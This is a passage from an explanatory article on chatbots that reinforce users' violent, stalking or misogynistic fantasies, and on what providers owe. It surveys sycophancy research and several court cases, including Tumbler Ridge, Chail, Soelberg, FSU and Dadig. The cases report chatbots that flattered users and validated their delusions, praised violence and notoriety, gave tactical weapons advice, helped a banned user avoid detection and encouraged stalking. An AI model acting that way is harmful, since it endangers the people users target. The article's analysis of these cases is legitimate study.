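# Chatbots that reinforce users' violent, harassing or misogynistic fantasies, and what their providers owe

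## How a chatbot can feed a fantasy, and what a duty of care is

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a computer program that writes replies to whatever a person types. Most people use one for work, study or company, but some have spent weeks or months talking to one about hurting, pursuing or hating other people, and a few of them have then done harm. Victims and their families now argue in court that the chatbot's provider, the company behind it, shares the blame. In the suits over the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fuelled the accused woman's violent fantasies, according to Claims Journal's *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (2026). OpenAI answers that the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively, that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times, and that the company had no legal duty to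 alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A federal judge has refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, but that ruling concerns access to the evidence, not fault. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, describes the wider dispute as one between a developer's responsibility to report threats and its duty to protect users' confidentiality.

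### What happens in a chat session

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The model keeps no record of the user between replies, so the application runs the whole conversation through it again at every turn. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that each turn's input contains all the earlier messages plus the newest one, and that the reply is then added to the input for the next turn.

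A model's earlier replies become part of the input for its next one. Suppose a man types that a former colleague ruined his life, and the model replies that his anger makes complete sense. The next input then shows an adviser who has already taken his side, and another sympathetic reply is a likely continuation. Two hundred messages later, half the messages in the input may be the model's own sympathetic replies.

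A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, up to a million tokens on Anthropic's larger models, or several long novels. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the application can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Either way, a doubt expressed in the model's replies in the first week may be lost while the conversation continues on the same theme.

Memory features extend this beyond a single conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT could save facts from April 2024, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes notes on the user without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. Users can read and correct a summary of the notes, and can turn off both saved memories and the use of past chats,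 as OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains.

OpenAI's own examples, a diver's camera equipment and a vegetarian's diet, are harmless, but a grievance is also a recurring fact about a person. Someone who spent March writing about an ex-girlfriend who "humiliated" him could open a new chat in May, ask for help with a letter, and get a reply that draws on what he said about her. Whether a chatbot would store a grievance like that depends on its provider's rules for memory.

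### Why replies lean towards agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or implies even when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Grievances tend to mix claims a chatbot can accept with claims it should resist. If a user writes that her manager humiliated her in a meeting and that everyone in the room deserves to suffer for it, a good reply can accept the first claim but has to resist the second, while a sycophantic reply accepts both.

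Training is part of the explanation. A provider trains a model first on general text, then on examples of good replies, and then with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some of these ratings are based on human judgments. Human raters compare two replies and pick the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores new replies accordingly. If raters favour the reply that takes the user's side somewhat more often than they should, the reward model learns to give agreement a small bonus.

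Shapira and colleagues work out what optimisation does with such a bonus. In an idealised form of the training, the probability of each reply changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β stands for how strongly the training favours high scores. In an invented example, a model sides with a user's mistaken belief half the time before this stage, and agreeing replies score half a point more than correcting ones. With β at 2, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the share of agreeing replies rises from 50% to about 73%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, the same training would raise that to just under 3%. The extra half point therefore raises the share of agreeing replies most when the model was close to evenly split, which is far more likely on a question such as whether an ex-partner acted out of malice than on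 a sum.

Raters favour agreement less strongly than the usual account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings and found that raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the preference was strongest where agreement was warranted. There was one exception that bears directly on grievances. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the grading system had marked as wrong. In another collection, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable reply on such claims, so the preference depends a good deal on whom the provider asks and how.

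The same bias can enter when a model replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a marking scheme for "supportiveness", without any mention of sycophancy, and the scheme rewarded replies that validate the user's views and penalised those that challenge them.

One public failure of this kind was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update's training had included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI, which withdrew the update within days, said the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad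 effect. Later experiments in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also link stored user profiles to more agreement in several models, though not in all.

### Assistants, companions and role-play

Products differ in how much agreement they invite. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is for tasks, while a companion offers friendship, mentorship, family or romance, and the user can often choose its background, personality, avatar and voice, as *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), the two increasingly run on the same architectures, and a companion is distinguished by its relational purpose and the settings that serve it. Replika, one of the best-known companions, lets users name the character, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and speak to it in voice calls. It also remembers past conversations, which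 keeps the relationship going.

Users often turn to general-purpose chatbots for companionship and to companion chatbots for practical help. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion and about a tenth of Replika users went to it for practical help. The paper's own survey and interviews, with heavy users of both products, found people who confided in ChatGPT and people who drafted text with Replika.

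The blur also matters for legislation. A 2025 California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Before the bill passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that this definition might cover ordinary virtual assistants, even though the bill excluded bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

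In role-play the model speaks as a character, either because the user asks for one or because the provider has put a description of the character before the conversation. To do this well, the model has to stay in character, since an adoring partner who keeps objecting or a villain who recommends counselling spoils the scene. Agreement in role-play may therefore have little to do with sycophancy in the sense above, because the user has asked for it. This makes such replies hard to judge afterwards, because one reader can take a sentence as fiction and another can take it as encouragement, and the user may have taken it as both.

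An assistant can also drift from its usual manner when nobody has asked it to play a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activity of three openly available models through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their normal assistant pattern in coding and writing sessions, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI itself. Triggers included emotional disclosure by the user and requests to write in a particular voice. The user's latest message predicted how close the model would be to its assistant pattern much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, so the drift seems to depend heavily on what the user keeps writing. The users were played by AI models, and 15 turns is short compared with conversations that last for months.

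### From fantasy to threat

Threat assessment, the professional practice of judging whether someone is moving towards violence, treats violence as the end of a path. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* lists four steps: ideation, planning, preparation and implementation. Police Chief Magazine's *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent* adds a grievance before ideation and divides implementation into breaching the target's security and attacking. Five terms need to be distinguished when the only evidence is what someone typed to a chatbot.

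| Term | Meaning | An invented line of chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | An imagined scene, with or without any wish to act | "Write the scene where the boy they laughed at comes back and they're all scared of him." |
| Violent ideation | Recurring thoughts of harming others | "Every night I lie there picturing my old boss getting hurt, and it's me doing it." |
| Intent | A decision to do harm | "I've made up my mind. I'm going to hurt him." |
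| Plan | Thought about whom, when, where and how | "He walks home alone on Thursdays, so it'll be a Thursday." |
| Threat | An expression of intent to do harm | "Put this in a message to him: I'm coming for you." |

Violent ideation is common. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper on a questionnaire that measures it, cites a study in which 68% of American undergraduates said they had thought about killing someone at least once in their lives, and another in which more than a third of young people in Switzerland had imagined taking violent revenge. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) followed a Zurich cohort and found that such thoughts declined between the ages of 17 and 20. People typically imagine responding to a threat or a humiliation, not attacking someone unprovoked. Most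 people who have these thoughts never act on them, so the Texas toolkit treats violent thoughts as a reason for attention, not as confirmation of danger. It also warns that the move from thought to act can be quick.

A threat does not really belong at the top of this ladder, because it is something a person expresses, while the other four terms describe what is in a person's mind. Some people make threats they don't intend to carry out, and others plan violence without telling anyone. The US Department of Justice's *School Threats Prevention Resource Guide* gives a separate section to the difference between making a threat and posing one. *Threat Assessment in Schools* (2018), a set of training slides, defines a threat as an expression of intent to do harm, without specifying who must receive it. By that definition, the line under "intent" in the table is already a threat when typed to a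 chatbot, even if no person ever reads it.

### Negligence, warnings and defective products

Most of the legal argument starts from negligence, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they caused by carelessness. A plaintiff normally has to prove four things.

1. Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, which VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* explains as the basic obligation not to cause harm or an unreasonable risk of harm.
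2. Breach: the defendant fell short of what a reasonable person, or a reasonable professional, would have done.
3. Causation: the breach led to the injury.
4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a real loss, such as an injury or a death in the family.

According to the UBC Wiki entry on Canadian negligence law, some scholars prefer five elements because "cause" covers two separate ideas. The factual question is whether the attack would have happened without the chatbot's replies. The legal question is whether the harm was close enough to the carelessness for the defendant to be held responsible. Both are difficult with chatbots because a person chose to attack after the chatbot replied.

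A duty of care usually concerns the defendant's own conduct. A duty to warn goes further, requiring someone to alert a potential victim or the police about someone else's conduct. Courts in common-law countries have been slow to impose this duty on strangers and generally look for a special relationship, such as that between therapist and patient. OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits depends on this point. The company argues that it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

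Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's behaviour. The plaintiff tries to show a design defect, a flaw that makes the product unreasonably dangerous even when it works as its maker intended. In many American states, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot every night that his former wife deserves to be hurt, and the chatbot agrees. An automated classifier flags the conversation for review, an employee reads it and closes the file, and a month later the man attacks her. If she sued for ordinary negligence, the question would be whether the company took reasonable care in testing and running the system. If she relied on a duty to warn, the question would be whether the employee should have contacted her or the police. A design-defect claim could go ahead even if nobody at the company had read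 the conversation, because it would be about how the company built a chatbot that agreed with him.

These distinctions have led to four views of what providers owe. Some regard the chatbot as a defective product. They argue that agreeable replies, memory and personas are design choices, and that the provider is responsible for the injuries they cause. Others argue that a provider must act once it learns that a user is dangerous. Providers and their defenders reject both views and argue that a company owes no such duty to strangers, because their injuries come from another person's decision. Critics of surveillance object to monitoring private conversations and reporting users to the police, because this will also harm people who were never going to hurt anyone.

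## Attacks by users who had discussed violence with a chatbot

The four views draw on the same few cases, and much of what the public knows about those cases comes from people who are suing. In one case, an English judge had the messages in evidence when he sentenced the defendant. The evidence for the others consists of legal complaints, chat logs that journalists obtained and statements from the providers. All of the cases became public because someone died, faced arrest or went to court, and the record contains almost nothing about people who typed similar things and hurt no one.

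### Tumbler Ridge, from the flag to the lawsuits

Jesse Van Rootselaar was 18 when she attacked the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that she had dropped out of school, been hospitalized involuntarily, and engaged heavily with violent and extremist material online, and that she had a history of suicidal thoughts and drug abuse. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Police also once took guns from the house and later returned them, but the authorities say she used different guns in the attack.

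The plaintiffs cite a conversation from spring 2025 in which the Canadian school shooter told ChatGPT about violent thoughts (Johnson, *'Barbie with a body count'*, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to court filings described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). A group of employees debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

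OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company says it saw no credible or imminent planning, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The word "planning" in the flag does not necessarily contradict this, since it may only be the name of a classifier category. How the employees interpreted the conversations after reading them matters more, and the parties disagree about that.

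Plaintiffs in a group of lawsuits reported in early September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The two sides dispute whether a department concerned with the company's public standing overruled staff who handled such cases and thought the danger serious enough for a referral, or whether OpenAI's leaders made an honest judgement that turned out badly. Internal messages and sworn testimony could settle this, but no court has yet ruled.

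After the ban, Van Rootselaar got past OpenAI's systems for keeping banned users out and opened a second account, on the same device according to the filings. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, said OpenAI discovered the account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named the shooter. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT congratulated her with the words "you escaped the cage, Jess" and then advised her on how to avoid the company's attention. In another reply they quote, the chatbot reasoned that because nobody had contacted her, OpenAI was almost certainly just enforcing its terms of service, and that this was lucky. The reply was correct that OpenAI had not gone to the police.

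On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were hurt. OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days later. When the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had known of her account since June, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it looked from the outside as if OpenAI could have prevented the deaths.

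The province's chief coroner ordered an inquest with a wider scope than any of the lawsuits. According to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the inquest will examine AI's role, how the shooter got her weapons, whether state systems failed, and what mental health care is available in remote areas.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI has since argued in court that the law did not require it to alert them. These positions are compatible, because a company can regret a decision without admitting that it had a legal duty to decide otherwise.

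More than thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman, from people who were present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting, are now before one federal judge in San Francisco. By 18 September OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss suits by victims and families, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Three days later the province announced its own suit. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

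That same week, Mother Jones published what it described as parts of that history. It reported that OpenAI had closed the first account because she sought advice about mass-killing scenarios set at a real, well-known shopping mall, and that ChatGPT later gave her tactical advice through the second. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not answer requests for comment, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026). In response, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the report horrifying but would not discuss the conversations while the RCMP was still investigating.

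### The chat records made public in December 2026

Excerpts from the conversations became public on 8 December, when the plaintiffs' amended complaints were released with only narrow redactions after the judge refused to seal them entirely. The complaints are advocacy and quote the exchanges that help the plaintiffs, while the parties are still negotiating over the complete logs, according to Bot Mutiny.

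Much of the material takes the form of fiction. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports that one complaint describes ChatGPT writing violent stories for the shooter. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), the filings describe the school attack as a scenario she had already played out dozens of times with the chatbot. Other scenes were set in a university dormitory and a mall. The plaintiffs say that over several months ChatGPT wrote scenes that closely resembled the school attack, including the gunman's suicide at the end, and that none of these conversations led to a police report.

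The resemblance is only limited evidence that the stories influenced her. Fictional school shootings have a good deal in common with one another and with real ones, so some overlap would be likely anyway. What the stories show about ChatGPT also depends on whether it filled out a scene from a one-line prompt or turned her step-by-step notes into prose. The number of repetitions is stronger evidence. A person writing a story might return to a scene several times to improve it, but dozens of versions of the same massacre, from a user whom the company had already banned over gun violence, suggest a preoccupation.

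The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT told her an attack would make her famous and described the fan art and admiring posts that would follow. They also allege that when she asked why people would idolise her, its reply validated her wish for notoriety. If the quotations are accurate and complete, these replies are hard to defend as storytelling, because they address her by name and concern what strangers would think of her.

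Between June 2025 and February 2026, according to the complaint, the attacker asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about weapons and explosives, and it treated them as routine. The plaintiffs also allege that, less than three hours before she began the attack on the school, it sent her a message with advice on timing.

OpenAI describes the same conversations very differently. Besides complaining of selective quotation, it says that by its own count ChatGPT refused over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 replies. Bot Mutiny, relaying a report by TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI is not necessarily denying what the plaintiffs quote.

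Both accounts can be true, because a chatbot can refuse a request and then comply with a reworded version a minute later. The number of refusals is also hard to interpret without the number of requests that a careful system ought to refuse. If she made 2,000 such requests, 1,800 refusals would mean that ChatGPT refused nine in ten, but if she made 9,000, it refused only one in five. These figures are invented, but the complete logs would contain the real ones, along with what happened after each refusal.

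A high count of refusals may even help the plaintiffs on one point. If most of the roughly 1,800 refusals concerned violence, OpenAI's systems had repeatedly detected that something was wrong, and the company would have to explain why nobody looked at the account again. If many concerned other things, the count is weaker evidence of how well ChatGPT handled the danger.

The parties also disagree about changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The plaintiffs say the updates made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she disliked them. After a series of "safe-completion" responses, which help only as far as OpenAI's safety rules allow, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. This is some evidence that the newer version frustrated her, but it doesn't show whether she used another model or what she asked it. A 90%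 fall from heavy use can also still leave many conversations, and according to the plaintiffs' timeline, she consulted ChatGPT on the day of the attack.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle masked and armed and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He gave himself up and nobody was hurt. He later admitted making a threat to kill, possessing an offensive weapon and committing an offence under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

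Early that December, Chail had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, and over the following weeks they exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them romantic or sexual. He told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". He came to believe that Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after he died.

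Before he wrote any of this, Chail already wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command fired on an unarmed crowd in India, and he had combined the idea with a fantasy drawn from the *Star Wars* films. Prosecutors said he had also applied for security and military posts, hoping to get close to the royal family. He was lonely, depressed and suicidal, and by the time he went to Windsor he was psychotic. However, the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts, and had acted on them, before the psychosis began.

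This chronology makes it very unlikely that Chail got the idea from Replika. The chatbot may have helped him hold on to it through the last three weeks, when a friend might have been alarmed. The court did not have to decide whether Replika had this effect, because it was sentencing Chail, and Replika's provider, Luka, was not on trial. The facts of this case are the most firmly established of any described here, but the court did not rule on what a provider owes.

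### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months telling ChatGPT that people were watching him and plotting against him, and he posted videos of many of the conversations online.

He came to believe, among other things, that his mother had tried to poison him. ChatGPT affirmed that this was a "betrayal", according to Mother Jones's account of a lawsuit that Adams's estate filed against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. The suit appears to be the first to claim that the chatbot encouraged a murder. It alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly assured him he was not delusional and agreed that an ordinary printer in the house might be a surveillance device. The Wall Street Journal had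 earlier reported that he used ChatGPT's memory feature.

Soelberg had been unwell long before the killing. The Journal described a history of heavy drinking, suicide attempts and encounters with the police, and he had moved back in with his mother after a divorce. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking, said it would review the complaint, and cited its work on recognising distress. No court has found that the chatbot contributed to the killing.

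The conversations he made public contain no discussion of killing his mother. That sets the case apart from Tumbler Ridge, because a system that searched only for violent language could have found nothing to flag in them. The danger came from a false belief about a particular person he lived with. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the complete history, so the unpublished conversations may include discussion of killing her.

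A wrongful-death suit filed in March 2026 makes a similar allegation against Google. The plaintiffs say its Gemini chatbot exploited a Florida man's emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions. During one mission, they say, he was armed and came close to carrying out an attack near Miami's airport. He later killed himself, and the suit alleges that Gemini encouraged him to do so. Google responded that its safeguards generally work well but that AI models are not perfect. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot supplied the missions as well as agreeing with an existing delusion, which would be a more serious charge than the one in the Soelberg case and one that no court has tested yet.

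### Florida State University

A gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there. The public evidence about his use of ChatGPT is unusually direct, because WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained the chat logs from a state attorney's office and compared them with the police timeline. Mother Jones quotes the station's findings.

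In earlier conversations he had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what legal consequences school shooters face, and asked when the student union would be busiest. Minutes before the first shot, he asked a practical question about his weapon. ChatGPT answered it and offered to tailor the answer if his weapon was a different model. The published extracts do not show the chatbot praising violence or siding with him against anyone. It gave useful answers in its usual helpful tone, and the offer to tailor them reads like routine customer service.

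Each of these questions could be innocent on its own. A law student might ask about sentencing, and someone who wants to avoid queues might ask when a building is busy. The plaintiffs' case depends on reading the questions together, alongside the suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's intentions and owed nobody a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI also says that, after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed was the gunman's and gave the information to the police on its own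 initiative.

The attack also had causes that did not come from ChatGPT. The young man was suicidal, as the logs show, and the local sheriff said the gun belonged to his stepmother, a deputy.

Mother Jones describes two other attacks that followed this pattern. In May 2025 a boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. He had made hundreds of queries to ChatGPT over nearly four months while preparing, according to a CNN report based on court documents. OpenAI has not commented publicly on that case. In January 2025 a suicidal army veteran blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT for practical advice. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity.

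That answer is somewhat convincing where a search engine would have produced the same page, but less so where the chatbot gathered scattered facts, fitted them to one person's situation and answered follow-up questions. In spring 2026, the magazine's reporter asked ChatGPT a practical question about firearms, first in neutral terms and then with a hint that the purpose might be sinister. ChatGPT gave detailed advice both times and added encouragement the second time. Two attempts are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a worrying hint was not always enough to stop ChatGPT from giving detailed advice.

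### The Texas suit against Character.AI

In the Texas case, the alleged violence took place within a family, and nobody died. In December 2024 the mother of a 17-year-old with autism, whom the complaint calls J.F., sued Google and Character.AI, a service on which users talk to characters created by the company or other users. The suit also included a second family's claims, which involved a younger girl and sexual content.

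J.F., a teenager, complained to a chatbot that his parents limited his screen time. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot character replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read news stories about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for his parents. Other characters allegedly taught him about self-harm and told him that his parents did not love him. His family says that he had been gentle, but that after he began using the service he withdrew to his room, lost weight, and attacked his parents when they tried to take his phone away.

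The remark about killing parents appears to be one of the clearest examples in the public record of a chatbot escalating a grievance. The son had complained about a rule, and the chatbot brought up murder in reply. The remark's effect on him is much less clear, because a struggle over a phone can also turn violent in a family that doesn't use Character.AI, and the legal complaint gives the parents' view of how their son changed. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation at the time and said it was building a separate model for teenagers. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle a number of suits by families in several states, including Texas, which would avoid a ruling on fault.

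### Belief, rehearsal and practical help

In these cases, chatbots appear to have supported a user's belief about the world or another person, helped a user rehearse an imagined attack, or given practical help. Some cases involve more than one of these.

Soelberg's case, like the allegations against Gemini and Character.AI, is mostly about whether the chatbot's replies made the user surer of something false, such as Soelberg's belief that his mother was poisoning him. Sycophancy is directly relevant here, and a provider could reduce the risk by training the model to resist false claims, without having to predict who will become violent. A plaintiff must still show that the belief would have been weaker, or would have done less harm, without the chatbot.

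Rehearsal is central to the Tumbler Ridge case, where the user reportedly returned to imagined shootings dozens of times. Chail's case belongs partly here, because he tried out the role of assassin with a companion chatbot that responded with admiration, and partly under belief, because he believed the companion was an angel. Rehearsal is the hardest category to judge from the text, because a thriller writer and a future attacker could ask for the same scene, and a chatbot that plays its part well would write it for both. Whether going over such scenes makes a person more likely to act is a question for psychology, and the plaintiffs can only assert an answer.

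When a chatbot gives practical help, as at Florida State University, the user may have already decided to attack, and the chatbot need not have agreed with him about anything. The relevant questions are whether it gave him help he could not easily have found elsewhere, and whether he had already revealed enough in the conversation for a careful provider to stop answering. Tighter limits on dangerous information would address such cases, though they would have done little to protect Suzanne Adams.

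The Tumbler Ridge complaints allege all three, which is one reason the case has become the centre of the dispute. A court could reject the claim that the stories prepared her for the attack and still find that the answers about weapons were negligent, or it could accept the first claim and reject the second. The three can also strengthen one another. A threat assessment specialist with psychiatric training described to Mother Jones half a dozen recent cases in which insecure people had sought technical information from chatbots. The specialist thought the answers made them feel powerful and as if they were getting away with something, and that this feeling was reinforcing.

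## Stalking and harassment of women by chatbot users

The harm from stalking builds up over months, through visits, calls, posts and letters, and the victim often knows who is responsible long before the police act. Two American cases suggest how a chatbot can add to that harm. In one, a man who had told his podcast audience that ChatGPT approved of him went to prison. In the other, a woman is suing OpenAI over documents that ChatGPT wrote about her.

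### Brett Dadig and the "haters"

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from the Pittsburgh area, recorded a podcast and considered himself a social media influencer. He often talked about wanting a wife and about his anger at women. Between May and November 2025 he harassed 11 women in Pennsylvania, Ohio, Florida, Iowa and New York, several of whom worked at gyms. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their photographs, names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. When gyms in one city banned him or someone there reported him to the police, he moved on to another city.

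Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* describes how Dadig treated one of the women. He met her at an event in June, called her his "future wife", and used her phone to send her parents a picture of them together, adding that he was excited to be their future son-in-law. The following Monday he appeared at the Pilates studio where she worked. Within weeks she stopped communicating with him because he was angry and overbearing. He sent her a nude photograph of himself, rang the studio repeatedly and posted about her online. On 16 August she obtained an emergency protection order, and police arrested him twice for violating it. She later moved home and cut her working hours because she feared he would come to the studio, according to the indictment.

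Federal prosecutors first charged Dadig on 7 November 2025. A grand jury indicted him alone on 14 counts (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*, 2025), so OpenAI faced no charge. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to 11 counts, which carried a maximum of 55 years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable" (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

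On the podcast, Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and his "best friend". Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* gives the longest extracts from his account of what it told him. He said ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue the podcast because it was creating "haters", which meant money. By his account, it also told him that people were organising around his name, "good or bad, which is the definition of relevance", and that God's plan was for him to build a platform. He said that when he asked about his future wife, it told him he might meet her at a gym. It also told him, he claimed, to keep posting so that she could recognise "the husband you already are", and to keep messaging women and visiting places where the "wife type" gathers.

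Much of this is therefore Dadig's own account of ChatGPT, as quoted by prosecutors. The phrases sound more like a chatbot than like Dadig, whose podcast was largely abuse, and he may have been reading them off a screen. But he also had an audience to impress and reason to pick the flattering lines. An editorial in TribLive noted that prosecutors had brought up his comments about AI and that he had not yet offered any defence. This makes the comments a little more credible, since he made them to his listeners and not in court, where blaming ChatGPT might reduce his punishment.

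The extracts leave out most of what he typed, which makes the replies difficult to judge. Telling a lonely man that he might meet someone at a gym is ordinary advice, but it was terrible advice for him, because gyms had banned him for harassing women and two women had obtained protection orders against him. The extracts don't show whether he had mentioned any of this. The replies about haters are harder to excuse, because he must have told ChatGPT that people were angry with him, and a sensible adviser would have asked why.

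Dadig's guilty plea establishes that he stalked and threatened the women, but not what ChatGPT contributed, because his guilt did not depend on where he found encouragement. Prosecutors said that he relied on the chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms and took its replies as encouragement to keep harassing them. But he also continued after bans, protection orders and arrests, so it is doubtful that a stricter chatbot would have stopped him. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from 404 Media, Court Watch's partner.

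### Doe v. OpenAI

A San Francisco woman sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026 under the name Jane Doe. She has better evidence of what ChatGPT wrote because her former boyfriend kept sending it to her, though she does not have his chat logs. Edelson PC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on her behalf, relies on the documents she received, the man's descriptions of his conversations, and emails between him and OpenAI that he copied to her. What follows is her account unless another source is named.

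According to Dupré, in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, began by using ChatGPT to talk through their breakup in 2024. After months of heavy use, he became convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. ChatGPT called it a "remarkable breakthrough", told him that powerful forces were watching him, and treated helicopters near his home as a sign of this.

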